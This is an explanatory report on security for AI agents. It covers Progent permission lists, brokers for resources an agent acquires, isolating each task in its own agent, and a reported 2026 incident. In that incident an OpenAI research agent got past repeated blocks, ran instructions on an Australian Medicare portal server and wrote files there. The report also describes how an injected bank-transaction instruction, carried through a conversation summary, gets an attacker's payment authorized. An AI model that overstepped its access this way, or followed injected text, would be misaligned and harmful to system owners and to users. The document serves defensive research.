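In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user's question gives no reason to pay anyone. The conversation then grows too long and is summarized, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and writes a new list that permits only one payment, to the attacker.

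Without any defence, attacks of this kind succeeded in 33 of 100 test cases. With Progent and a summary, they succeeded in 31, and in 26 when the researchers repeated the test. Progent had blocked these attacks before the summary was added, so the summary removed nearly all of its protection. The agent and the summarizer both used GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, so the rates probably don't apply to current products.

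The cause was where the summary appeared. The new permissions included the attacker's account in 16 of 30 runs when the program inserted the summary as a user message, but in none of 28 runs when it inserted the same text as tool output.

When a summary kept the attacker's account number, a warning made the permissions much less likely to name that account. They named it in 7 of 230 cases when the summary contained a word such as "suspicious", and in 349 of 536 when it didn't. Leaving the account number out was less effective than including a warning. Of 410 lists of permissions based on summaries without the number, 78 still allowed the attacker's payment, usually because they allowed payments to anyone.

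Better summaries can't fully solve the problem, as Fei and colleagues prove. Let *p*_L be the chance that the permissions allow a payment to an account named in a genuine record, and *p*_A the chance when an attacker wrote the record. For any system that sees only the text,

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well the best possible test could tell the two kinds of text apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If an attacker's invoice looks exactly like a real one, TV is 0, and the system will accept the false account as often as it accepts real ones.

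Their remedy, which gives the permission-writing model only the user's authenticated messages, let no attack through in 40 attacked runs and withstood eight more attacks designed to beat it. The software has to check the order and completeness of the messages as well as their origin. Otherwise an attacker could replay an old instruction or leave out the message in which the user cancelled it. But if Nora says "pay the account on the invoice", her message doesn't name an account, so the system must again rely on the invoice.

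### Accounts and credentials gained during a task

An agent can also add connections itself. Suppose Nora asks her assistant to send a client a manuscript that is too large for email, and it opens an account with a file-sharing service. The account is free, so it doesn't count against her spending limit. But it gives the assistant a fourth outbound channel, which raises the number of paths from 36 to 48 (4 × 3 × 4).

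Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that approving a purchase doesn't settle what the agent may do with the result. In their example, the agent's task allows it to spend $20 on one isolated computer with read-only access. The payment, price and delivery are all correct, but the provider returns an administrator's credential with access to outside networks. A refund would return the money but might leave the credential working.

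Under one proposal, a broker holds anything the agent acquires until software has confirmed with the provider what the acquired item can do. The broker then releases the item only if the rules allow it alongside what the task already holds. For example, a rule might let a task have permission to read private data or to publish, but not both.

Their implementation accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The researchers wrote these sequences themselves, so the result shows that the software follows its rules but doesn't measure how often agents acquire dangerous resources. The design also assumes that every acquisition goes through the broker and that providers supply reliable records. The broker treats missing evidence as a refusal, so Nora's new file-sharing account would stay locked unless the service could describe what the account allows in a format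 the broker can read.

### The Medicare portal: reaching a system nobody connected

In June 2026 an agent went beyond any list of connections. OpenAI researchers had asked the internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research public spending on medicines using the internet. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents released in the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then retrieved public and non-public files from a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

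Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on September 24. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese said the agent had tried different techniques and gained unauthorized access. The government had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information. According to the AI Incident Database, officials also said the agent got past repeated blocks and wrote files to an internal server.

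A day later, Martin (2026) questioned in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* whether the agent had needed to hack anything. Archived code showed the website sent visitors to a guest address that required no login. The code also exposed internal file names. The files the agent wrote might have been temporary chart images, which the site had long created for each request. Neither side had released the agent's logs.

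In a notification that became public later, OpenAI said the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, "without a private account or password". The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, confirmed on September 15 that a vulnerability existed.

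The two accounts are therefore compatible. The agent didn't break through a login because it didn't need one, but the lack of a login doesn't make it acceptable to run instructions on someone else's server. OpenAI describes an overeager agent that nobody had attacked and that was doing ordinary research.

The lack of a login makes the case more troubling for blast radius. The agent had no Medicare account, token or connector, so a list of its granted permissions would not have included the portal. An agent with open internet access can reach any system that responds to it, including the 3,233 MCP servers that require no authentication. An agent looking for customer contacts could have read the 5,000 exposed records without a credential.

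Nothing outside the agent stopped it either. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the incident.

An allowlist could have prevented the access, but a research agent limited to listed sites may miss what it needs. Stored copies of pages, which ChatGPT uses in Lockdown Mode, would also have kept the agent off the live server. They would have been less useful here because the portal produces its statistics on request, so the answer may not be on any stored page.

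### One agent for each task

One response is to give each task its own agent, connected to only two or three services. Adding another service would then mean adding another agent, and no existing agent's reach would grow.

Suppose Nora has ten services like mail, each of which holds private data, receives untrusted content and can send data out. An agent connected to all ten has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible leak paths, because any service can supply the untrusted content, the private data or the way out. Ten agents with one service each have ten paths in total, and a hijacker who takes over one agent reaches only that agent's service.

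This works only as long as the agents stay isolated from each other. If they can send each other free text, an injection in one service can reach an agent connected to another, and all 1,000 paths may return. A shared memory or folder has the same effect. Separation also wouldn't have protected the Medicare portal, since that agent needed no private connection to reach it.

Nora's work often involves more than one agent. Sending a client a contract, for example, requires moving the file from the agent that reads her documents to the one that sends mail. If she moves it herself, the mail agent gets only that file instead of the whole folder, but she has to make a decision each time.

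Software can automate some crossings by passing only values of a fixed type. To pay an invoice, the mail agent could send the payment agent an amount, a due date and the number of a payee on Nora's existing list. An attacker could still change the amount, up to her €300 daily limit, but couldn't pass on an instruction or add a payee. A letter to a client has no fixed form, so this method would not help with much of her correspondence.

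More flexible crossings need separate channels for instructions and data, like those Peters-Gill and colleagues added to agents protected by CaMeL. The channels lowered the agents' success rate slightly, on top of the much larger drop from CaMeL itself.

Narrow permissions also work poorly when one request leads to another. Fei and colleagues tested agents on two tasks in sequence, without attacks or summaries. The agents completed the second task in 41 of 60 sessions when Progent wrote new permissions for each request, but in only 7 when it kept the permissions from the first. If each task had its own agent, the first would have to hand over to the second at that point, and whatever it passed on would add to what the second could reach.
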